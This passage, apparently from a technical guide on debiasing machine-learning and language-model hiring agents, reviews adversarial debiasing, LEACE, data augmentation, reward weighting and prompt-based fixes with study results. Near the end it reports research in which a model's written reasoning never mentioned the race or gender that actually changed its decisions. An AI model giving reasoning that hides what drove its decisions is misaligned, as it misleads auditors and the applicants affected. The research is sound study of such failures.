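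The weight on the protected variable has gone from +0.7 to −0.6. Since u averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so r cannot be inferred from the score.

Debiasing disadvantages some individuals. For two people with u = 1, the original model gives the person in group 1 a probability of 80% and the person in group 0 a probability of 67%. The debiased model gives them 65% and 77%, respectively. It scores each person relative to their own group's average, much like the race-norming that Congress banned in hiring in 1991.

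A US employer would therefore want to withhold r from the finished model. The method allows this, although Zhang and colleagues say that the predictor usually receives the protected attribute. In this example, withholding r would make the model useless, because any weight on u would raise group 1's scores, so exact parity would require a weight of zero. Real datasets have more features, so the predictor can rely more on those that predict the outcome without revealing much about the group.

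### The census income experiment

The main test used the same US census income data as Kamiran and Calders, with sex as the protected attribute, equalized odds as the goal and a logistic regression as the predictor. The first two rows of the table are the published error rates, and the other rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
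|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The error rates became nearly equal, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be 76.4% accurate, so the model lost about a sixth of its gain over that baseline.

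Part of the equality comes from new errors. The debiased model correctly identified 327 high-earning women, compared with 325 before debiasing. The false negative rates for women and men now match because the model missed 222 more high-earning men. The false positive rates converged because it wrongly labelled 193 more women and 164 fewer men as high earners. A lender using these predictions would refuse more creditworthy men and approve hardly any more creditworthy women.

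The impact ratio rose from 0.32 to 0.54, still far below the four-fifths threshold, but the method's goal here was equalized odds, which can be met without passing that threshold. In the recorded incomes, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men are high earners, so even perfect predictions would have an impact ratio of 0.36. A developer who needs to pass the four-fifths rule has to give the adversary only the output and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

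The positive predictive values, which were almost equal before, moved far apart, as Chouldechova's identity requires when error rates match but base rates differ.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved that the predictor meets the chosen criterion if training converges and several other conditions hold. Let W\* and U\* be the final weights of the predictor and the adversary. Let W₀ be predictor weights that give everyone the same output, and U₀ the best adversary weights that ignore the output. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights, so any point with no downhill direction is the lowest point overall. It also assumes that this loss is concave in the predictor's weights, so any point with no uphill direction is the highest. Then

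L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀)

The adversary has minimized its loss, so ignoring the predictor's output can't reduce it further. The predictor has maximized that same loss, so switching to a constant output can't increase it. If the output is constant, no adversary can do better than the best one that ignores it, and that adversary's loss is the same whatever the predictor does. These comparisons form a chain that starts and ends with that adversary's loss, so all the losses in the chain are equal, and the final adversary gains nothing from seeing the output.

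The projection leaves only the part of the task gradient that is perpendicular to the adversary's gradient, so the two can't cancel each other out. The predictor can therefore converge only where the adversary's gradient is zero. With a plain penalty and no projection, training could converge at a point where the benefit of slightly more accuracy equals the penalty for revealing slightly more about the group.

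The proof also requires an adversary that achieves the lowest possible loss, because the output Ŷ might not improve a weak adversary's predictions of the group Z even when there are real differences that it fails to detect. The lowest possible loss is H(Z | Ŷ), the uncertainty about Z that remains given Ŷ. It equals H(Z), the uncertainty without the output, only if Z and Ŷ are independent, which is demographic parity. For equalized odds, both quantities are also conditional on the true label.

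A large disparity can have only a small effect on the adversary's loss. In the earlier example of the screening agent that advanced 52% of group A and 31% of group B, the best possible adversary would guess the group correctly only 60.5% of the time. Its loss would be 0.670, compared with 0.693 for guessing blindly. An adversary can therefore perform almost at chance even when the impact ratio is 0.60.

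Neural networks break these assumptions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their losses have many local minima and maxima, so an adversary may get stuck at a much worse solution than another adversary could find. Training may also fail to converge, even when the assumptions hold. Suppose the adversary's loss is u × w, where u is the adversary's only weight and w is the predictor's. This loss satisfies the convexity and concavity assumptions, and the solution is u = w = 0. But if both models take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01. After 100 steps, they are about 64% further away than when they started.

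### Instability in practice

In the census experiment, training at first often produced models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by raising the penalty weight α over time, setting it to √t at step t. They also reduced the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of α and the step size still shrank towards zero. The predictor could learn the task while the penalty was weak, before the growing penalty pushed it to remove information about sex. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make training diverge.

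Later tests found similar problems. When *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) applied adversarial debiasing to the census data, the gap in selection rates was 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points and accuracy was 81.6%. The paper's own method, which adds a fixed mathematical penalty and needs no second model, had a gap of 2.1 ± 0.9 points and an accuracy of 83.0%. Researchers proposing a rival method may not tune the older one as carefully, but the large variation fits what Zhang and colleagues reported. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested 136 combinations of datasets and protected attributes and found that adversarial debiasing tended to rank well but often lowered accuracy a lot.

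*Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which uses an adversary to correct errors in statistical estimates, found that the adversary usually helped but that an ordinary model sometimes did better. The suspected cause is that adding an adversary makes the gradient less smooth. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the gradient also changes abruptly when the adversary's gradient reaches zero. The projection disappears and the full task gradient returns, which can push the predictor back towards using the proxy.

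A developer should report the spread of results over several training runs. Using the test data to choose the fairest of ten runs would make the method look more reliable than it is.

### Adversaries on hidden layers

In text models, developers often attach the adversary to a hidden layer instead of the output. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier makes the decision from those numbers. If the representation contains no information about the protected attribute, decisions based only on the representation cannot depend on that attribute, even for tasks the developer adds later. This requirement is much stricter than removing the information from a single output.

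The usual technique is gradient reversal. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation through unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. As the adversary learns to predict the attribute, the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimizes its task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. Gradient reversal does not use projection, so training can settle at a compromise between task accuracy and hiding the attribute.

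Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial debiasing works. They trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: judging whether a tweet was positive or negative, and whether it mentioned another user. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the tweet author's race, gender or age. The race labels were inferred from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Each group made up half the data, so chance accuracy is 50%.

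| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without an adversary | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In every case the adversary's accuracy was close to 50%, so anyone watching the training would have concluded that the attribute was gone. In the sentiment test, the adversary scored 49.0%, while an attacker with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, scored 56.0%. A decision based entirely on the signal the attacker found would favour one group by 12 percentage points.

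One likely reason is that the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, while the attacker can train on the final version for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg also found rarer words in the tweets whose writers' race the attackers consistently identified. They suggest that these words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group.

Strengthening the adversary helped only a little. Larger adversaries worked for some attributes but not others. Raising λ to 5 prevented the encoder from learning the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but training failed with ten.

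### Whether the leaked information matters

The attackers may have found patterns that existed only in those tweets. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* and tested the attackers on other writing. An attacker trained without adversarial debiasing guessed age with 67.9% accuracy on test tweets from the same collection, but only 50% to 51% on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. After adversarial training, most results on new material were also near chance, although age in blogs reached 55.1%.

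If an encoder's apparent bias disappears when it is tested on new authors, it probably won't discriminate against them on that basis. But Barrett and colleagues didn't repeat the race experiments, where dialect gives a stronger and probably more general signal. Their results are mainly a reason to test for leaked information on new people from a new source. Such a test is also closer to how an agent will be used.

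More recent work has found the same weakness in other kinds of data. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a newly trained logistic regression could still recover attributes after adversarial training, though its accuracy fell in most cases as the penalty increased.

Partial removal can still be useful. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes an experiment on CT scans in which researchers flipped the lung cancer labels of a growing share of male patients. With the original representations, the gap in error rates between men and women came close to its maximum of 1. With adversarially debiased representations, it never exceeded 0.046. But a small gap doesn't show that the predictions were good, because a model that can't distinguish men from women may spread the errors caused by the false labels across both.

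### Several different adversaries

Adding more adversaries achieves little if they all learn to detect the same clues to the protected attribute. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) adds a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' internal representations, which pushes each one to detect different clues.

They trained sentiment classifiers on tweets in which 80% of the happy messages were in one dialect and 80% of the sad ones in another, then tested them on balanced data. The last two columns show how accurately a new linear classifier could recover the dialect, which served as a proxy for race.

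| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false negative rates (points) | Gap in false positive rates (points) | Dialect recovered from hidden layer | Dialect recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three similar adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
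| INLP (repeated linear removal) | 68.5% | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Training with diverse adversaries produced the smallest gaps, and the results varied less between runs than with similar adversaries. Accuracy rose because dialect and mood were linked in the training data but not in the test data, so relying on that link had caused errors. Accuracy probably won't improve in this way when the test data contains the same bias as the training data.

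The hidden layer hardly changed, partly because Han and colleagues kept a large pretrained encoder fixed and trained only the layers above it. A linear classifier could still recover the dialect from the hidden layer about 84% of the time, even though the gap in false negative rates had shrunk by almost three quarters. INLP removed much more information from the hidden layer but left most of the gap in place. A model can therefore contain information about a group that has little effect on its decisions, and an auditor who measured only that information or only the gap would misjudge these models.

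### When complete removal creates a new disparity

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing every trace of the protected attribute from the hidden layer can make a model less fair. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, so do the decisions based on it, and the model satisfies demographic parity. Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ, as in the earlier example of the three invented screening agents. Under demographic parity, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 19 percentage points in the census test data of Zhang and colleagues.

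The alternative is to make the distributions match only among people with the same label, which leads to equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues compared several techniques, including adversarial training, found that most failed to remove the information, and ran their main tests with one that succeeded. These are their results for the census income data:

| Goal for the hidden layer | AUC | Gap in selection rates (points) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
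|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.89 | 40 | 28 |
| Same distribution in every group | 0.79 | 4 | 40 |
| Same distribution within each label | 0.86 | 17 | 8 |

Matching the groups overall nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates but widened the equalized-odds gap. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found adversarial training beneficial partly because it hadn't fully removed the attribute.

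Matching within labels is also more reliable over time. If the share of suitable applicants in one group changes but suitable applicants look the same as before, the representations still match within each label but no longer match overall. In medicine, however, if patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, matching within labels hides that difference from the model's users.

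### Removing the linear trace directly

A developer can edit a model's representations after training instead of training the model against an adversary. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representations, finds the direction it relies on, and removes that direction from every representation. A new linear classifier can often predict the attribute from a different direction, so the developer repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than chance.

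Each round also deletes some useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, which removes the direction between the two groups' averages, kept linear classifiers from identifying the group about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and changed the rest of the representation less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why with a theorem. No linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. A group's average linear score equals the score of its average representation, so when these representations are identical, a linear classifier has no difference in average scores to use.

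LEACE makes the smallest change that gives the groups equal averages. For two groups, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where x is a person's representation, μ the overall average, d the difference between the groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. The ratio is an estimate of the person's group membership from x, and LEACE subtracts that much of the difference between the groups. Suppose a representation has two numbers with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first differs on average between the groups. Simply deleting the first number would lose everything it contained. LEACE replaces it with the value that the second number would predict, so the relationship between them partly survives.

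The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies, using a classifier to identify each person's profession. LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women in the share of correct identifications from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap grew to 15.8 points. A developer who retrains anything after the edit therefore has to measure the gap again.

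A nonlinear model can still tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. If half of group A has a value of −1 and half has +1, while everyone in group B has 0, both groups average 0, but squaring the value separates them perfectly. Even a cut-off of 0.5 would advance half of group A and nobody from group B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in four image models' representations of face photographs. After LEACE, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, but small neural networks recovered the attributes it was meant to remove in new photographs, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.90.

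*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap with nonlinear removal, repeatedly projecting along the gradients of a neural network that predicts the attribute. However, *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every possible nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

LEACE in its usual form also matches the groups overall, so it has the same problem Parikh and colleagues described. He and colleagues studied the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of the images with a tube showed the condition, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear diagnosis model from 0.907 to 0.731, while a variant that equalizes the averages separately for patients with and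 without a collapsed lung reduced it only to 0.865. Both left about the same amount of information about the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the stronger of two attackers detected it with an AUC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the variant.

For a protected attribute, this variant is the linear counterpart of an equalized-odds adversary, and it suits a developer who trusts the labels. The overall version is closer to demographic parity. Developers can calculate either in one pass without adversarial training. *LEACE* shows how to apply the edit to each layer of a language model in turn, so the edit is an option for agents that screen applicants.

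## Applying the corrections to language-model agents

Researchers developed reweighting and adversarial debiasing mostly for datasets in which each person has one recorded group and one outcome. An agent's training data usually isn't structured this way. The record of an agent screening one applicant might run to thirty steps, including searches, notes and an email, and any of them could differ between groups. For example, an agent could advance men and women equally often but ask women for more references. The records rarely state anyone's group, although a name, a college or a hobby may reveal it. Most organizations that use agents rent the underlying model, so they can't retrain it.

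A correction can still enter at several points.

| Point of correction | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mixture | How often training draws on each kind of text | The model's developer |
| Swapped copies | Extra examples with names or gendered words exchanged | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Task records | How much each recorded case counts | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
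| Preference pairs | How much each comparison counts, or a fairness penalty on the reward model | Anyone who trains a reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | The strength of the training signal for each group, or a penalty on the gap | Anyone who runs this training |
| Hidden states | A penalty when an adversary recovers the group, or a direct edit | Anyone with the model's weights |
| Instructions, inputs and outputs | What the model reads, and which outputs take effect | Any deployer |

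### Pretraining text and swapped copies

During pretraining, a developer can sample text by or about an underrepresented group more often, or remove passages that stereotype it. Measuring the effect would mean training the whole model at least twice. Because this is so expensive, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) write in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that fine-tuning is often the only feasible test. No one appears to have published an experiment that changed an agent's pretraining mixture and then measured the agent's actions.

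Counterfactual data augmentation takes fewer resources. The developer copies a sentence such as "The surgeon said he was late", changes "he" to "she", and trains the model on the copy, usually together with the original. The job then no longer predicts the pronoun. A variant swaps the words in randomly chosen sentences, which keeps the dataset the same size.

Mechanical swaps can produce unnatural text and weaken the model's general language ability. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the model they were correcting. This reduced gender bias while preserving language ability in five models, but the largest, Llama-3.2-1B, is far smaller than the models behind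 most current agents.

Görge and colleagues found that swaps often go wrong in real text. A human checker judged only 40% of simple gender swaps correct, 23% of age swaps and 6% of religion swaps. Having a language model check grammar and facts raised these figures to 77% for gender, 78% for age and 46% for religion, but the check left only about 1,300 usable swaps for age and 1,200 for religion, too few to balance the data.

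They then fine-tuned three models on text with checked gender swaps, after removing strong stereotypes. Unusually, they also fine-tuned each model on the original text, to separate the effect of the correction from that of further training. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. HellaSwag tests everyday reasoning. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show the share of gendered words that matched the stereotype when the model completed sentences about jobs.

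| Version of the model | HellaSwag accuracy | Male words, stereotypically male jobs | Female words, stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.0% | 79% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on original text | 53.6% | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on corrected text | 54.6% | about 50% | 74% |

Fine-tuning itself caused the loss of ability, since training on the original text did slightly more damage than training on the corrected text. The correction nearly removed the male stereotype but left the female one stronger than ordinary fine-tuning did. Görge and colleagues had added copies only for the underrepresented group, women, so the model saw more women in every job but no extra male nurses. On standard bias tests, ordinary fine-tuning often did as well as the correction or better. Researchers who compare a corrected model only with the untouched original can therefore credit the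 correction with an improvement that ordinary fine-tuning would also have produced.

### Task records

The same swaps work on transcripts of recruiters or agents handling cases. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women applied, and recruiters advanced 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the developer adds a copy of every record with the name and pronouns swapped but the decision unchanged, 50% of each group advances in the new data. But the individual mistakes remain. A good applicant whom a recruiter rejected because she was a woman now appears as both a woman and a man, and the model learns to reject both.

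A developer can also apply the weight formula from the earlier section to whole records, but has to account for their length. Fine-tuning software often averages the loss over tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so a record of 2,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 200. If recruiters wrote a page about each person they advanced and a line about each person they rejected, weights calculated per applicant won't balance the data. Dividing each weight by the length of the record fixes this. The developer can instead apply the weights only to the tokens that state the decision, which also avoids reweighting unrelated skills such as formatting an email.

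There appears to be no published experiment that reweighted an agent's task records by group and measured what the agent then did.

### Weighting preference pairs

Suppose a developer is training a reward model for a screening agent. In each preference pair, one response advances an applicant and the other rejects the same applicant. The men and women are equally qualified, but raters preferred the "advance" response in 60 of 100 pairs about men and 30 of 100 about women. The overall rate is 45%, and the usual formula gives these weights:

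| Group and preferred response | Pairs | Weight | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, advance | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Men, reject | 40 | 1.38 | 55 |
| Women, advance | 30 | 1.50 | 45 |
| Women, reject | 70 | 0.79 | 55 |

A reward model converts the difference d between two responses' scores into a probability that raters prefer the first, 1/(1 + e^(−d)). To match the unweighted labels, it must score "advance" 0.41 points above "reject" for men, which is ln(60/40), and 0.85 points below it for women. With the weights, it must score "advance" 0.20 points below "reject" for both men and women.

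Reinforcement learning can make the original gap much larger. It usually maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of how far the agent has moved from its starting model. The best agent under this objective multiplies its starting odds of advancing someone by e^(d/β). With even starting odds and a β of 0.5, the agent would advance 69% of men and 16% of women, compared with 60% and 30% for the raters. After weighting, it would advance 40% of each.

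Balancing favourable outcomes only works when one response is clearly better for the person it concerns. If two responses differ only in tone or detail, neither counts as the favourable outcome.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a fairness constraint to the reward model's training instead. The reward model learns the raters' choices as usual but incurs a penalty if it matches those choices better for one group than for another, and the penalty grows while the difference exceeds a set tolerance. They trained on PRISM, a preference dataset with demographic information, and tested the results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. In its ambiguous questions the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" and a stereotyped choice counts as bias. These are the results for their demographic parity version,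 where a bias score of 0 is ideal:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison included only the original language models, not an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may not come from the constraint.

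The constraint also relies on the raters' labels. In the hiring example, a reward model that reproduced the raters' preferences exactly would give their preferred response an average probability of 52% for men and 58% for women. A tolerance of 6 points would allow that entire gap, leaving the bias in place. When the labels favour one group, weighting the pairs is a more direct remedy.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a language model trained with their reward model will be at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error term. This does not guarantee that the model will be fair. In the BBQ test, the reward model chose the answers itself, and nobody seems to have trained an agent with such a reward model and then audited the agent's actions.

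### Group weights and penalties in reinforcement learning

A developer can also change how much the agent learns from each group. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to one prompt and learns from how each response's reward compares with the average. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai et al., 2025) divides this signal by √N × r̄, where N is the number of examples from a group and r̄ is the group's average reward. It applies a similar factor to each type of data. If a batch has 400 examples from one group with an average reward of 0.8, and 4 from another with an average of 0.5, the divisors are 16 and 1. Each example from the smaller group then counts 16 times as much as one from the larger group.

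In tests on QoQ-Med3-8B, a model that diagnoses disease from medical images, the method made the largest gap in F1 between demographic groups 42.7% smaller than ordinary GRPO did. Another version received no demographic labels and grouped cases by the pattern of rewards they produced, on the theory that cases that are hard for the model often come from underrepresented patients. On a second diagnostic model, MedGemma-4B, this version raised F1 by 12.5% compared with other bias-correction methods.

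The weights help with cases the model sometimes gets right, but not with those it always gets wrong, where help is most needed. If every response to a prompt is wrong, they all get the same reward, so the signal is zero and stays zero when divided by a small number.

Developers can also train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of this method based on group DRO. This version reportedly narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% without changing the average win rate. Like group DRO, it reproduces any prejudice in the labels.

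None of these weights changes which responses the reward model scores highly. If the reward model, like the one Demir and colleagues tested, scores responses higher when they are tailored to the group in the prompt, GRPO will train the agent to tailor its responses whatever weight each group has.

A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward when selection rates differ between groups. A selection rate can't be calculated from one applicant, so the developer has to measure the gap over a batch. With 32 applicants from each group and a selection rate near 50%, the gap has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the penalty would mostly reflect chance. Averaging over many batches would reduce this noise. No published study appears to have tested such a penalty on an agent that makes hiring or lending decisions.

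### Anti-bias instructions

Most deployers can change only the model's input, and the simplest change is to add an instruction not to discriminate. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested several such instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models had to approve or refuse 70 kinds of request, such as loans and visas, in English and Dutch, for people of varying age, gender and background.

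The best instruction told the model to disregard demographics and act as an unbiased expert, and set out steps for reaching a decision. It narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average, which would reduce a 10-point gap to about 7 points. Across all the instructions, the average reduction was 14.6% when the request stated the person's gender and background, but only 8.9% when a name suggested them, as is usually the case with résumés.

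Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans, and the differences were generally larger in Dutch. When GPT-4o answered in Dutch and the request stated the person's background, it was 3.7 percentage points more likely to approve African Americans than European Americans across all 70 requests, and 19.5 points more likely across the 10 for which its answer wasn't nearly certain anyway. An employer that tests an agent only in English can't assume the results hold in other languages.

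Earlier studies had found that anti-bias instructions could almost eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this when the model saw little more than a résumé and the instructions. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture.

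The instructions stopped working once Meta's details were added. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to "only accept candidates in the top 10%". Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Such gaps can be unlawful because Title VII also protects white and male applicants.

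When Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same, so the description's mention of people from all backgrounds doesn't seem to explain the direction of the gaps. An employer therefore can't easily predict which harmless-looking sentence will undo an instruction, and has to test the full prompt it intends to use.

### Editing internal representations

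Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models internally. The adversary described in the previous section usually reads one list of numbers per person, but a large language model has a separate list for every token at every layer. Few datasets label which tokens convey race or gender. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent against an adversary on its hidden states and measured its decisions.

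Editing the finished model is easier. Karvonen and Marks ran a model on invented texts about people of different races and genders. At each layer, they took the difference between the groups' average representations as a direction, u. They then replaced every representation v with

v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If these averages are 3 and 1, b is 2, and a résumé that scores 3.4 moves to 2, as does every other résumé. The edit is a close relative of LEACE and requires no retraining.

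In the realistic settings, the edit always brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1 point. The table shows its effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also reduced bias when résumés signalled race only through a college affiliation. The models favoured otherwise anonymous résumés that listed an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which Mobley attended, over those that listed one at Georgetown or Emory. The edit, which was based on explicit information about race, largely removed this gap. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan had cut racial bias in two smaller models by only about half and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

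This experiment is the best evidence so far that an internal correction can keep working under realistic prompts, but it covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. Although the prompt called the model a screening agent, each test was a single yes-or-no decision. The edit also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents access to GPT or Claude can't use it.

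### Hiding the group from the model that decides

A deployer who can't access a model's weights can remove information about race or gender from the text before giving it to the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared this with asking the model to ignore the information. For 65 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a promotion, they measured how far each answer was, in log-odds, from the answer the same model gave when the text didn't mention race or gender. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of "yes" changed by a factor of about 3.8.

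| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three partly narrowed the average gaps between groups but also changed how often the models answered "yes" overall. A large change in log-odds doesn't always reverse a decision, because an answer that was nearly certain may stay nearly certain.

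Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model worked much better. Both models usually adopted the fresh copy's answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. But the models rarely used this method well without being told to use it. Given a tool for consulting a fresh copy, GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and never when told not to discriminate. In a third of its attempts under the "ignore" instruction, it left a gendered pronoun in the text.

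A deployer should therefore redact the text with ordinary software rather than rely on the agent. The software should also redact tool results and stored memories. The agent still needs the applicant's name to send an email, so one model call can make the decision from the redacted file, and a separate step that cannot change the decision can send the email. Hobbies and other proxies will remain, as the Singapore résumé experiment showed.

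The deployer can also have the agent propose several actions and use a second model to choose among them before any takes effect. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a related method for generating text without access to the model's weights. The benefit may vary widely between models. When one of Choi and colleagues' reward models picked the best of ten responses, average toxicity fell by 81% for Gemma but by less than 10% for Phi and Qwen. This test also measured toxicity, which is only a weak proxy for unequal decisions.

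Some vendors let customers fine-tune a rented model. Customers who can't set weights for individual examples can resample the task records instead.

### Whether corrected answers mean corrected actions

Many tests of a correction assess what a model writes about different groups, but a model that passes them may still act unfairly. Huijzer and Chen found that the models that favoured some groups when approving requests showed almost no bias when summarizing the same requests, so an auditor who read only the summaries would have missed the problem.

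Written reasoning can be just as misleading. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either.

Training a model to give unbiased answers may strengthen other biased associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after training to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. When asked directly whether it agreed with negative statements about Black people, the trained model gave biased answers 8.1% of the time, down from 49.6% before training. But when asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it paired "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1%, where 50% would be neutral.

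Sun and colleagues traced this to the trained model treating "black" and "white" as colours, which probably failed to trigger what it had learned about racial bias. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, making the internal representations of these words more explicitly racial cut the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by doing the opposite, but they used résumés, which give the model much more to assess than race, unlike a word-matching test. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained 70B model linked the Black names with negative words only 38.5% of the time. Word matching is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a named applicant.

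Small differences can also grow when a model's output becomes an action. Suppose the probability of "advance" is 51% for one name and 49% for another. Written assessments of the two applicants might be indistinguishable, but an agent that always takes the more likely option would always advance the first applicant and never the second. Morla and colleagues predicted this kind of divergence, but it didn't appear as they expected in their single-call tests. No published experiment appears to have corrected a model's answers and then followed the model through a long task with real tool calls, so nobody knows how much of the correction would carry over.

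## Testing whether a corrected model is fair in use

A correction that works on the developer's own data may fail on new people. Before an agent makes real decisions, its model should pass a release test on records not used to build it. The test should measure several kinds of gap, include subgroups and repeat the training. It should also compare the corrected model with keeping the original model and giving each group its own cut-off, which takes much less work.

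### Setting up the test

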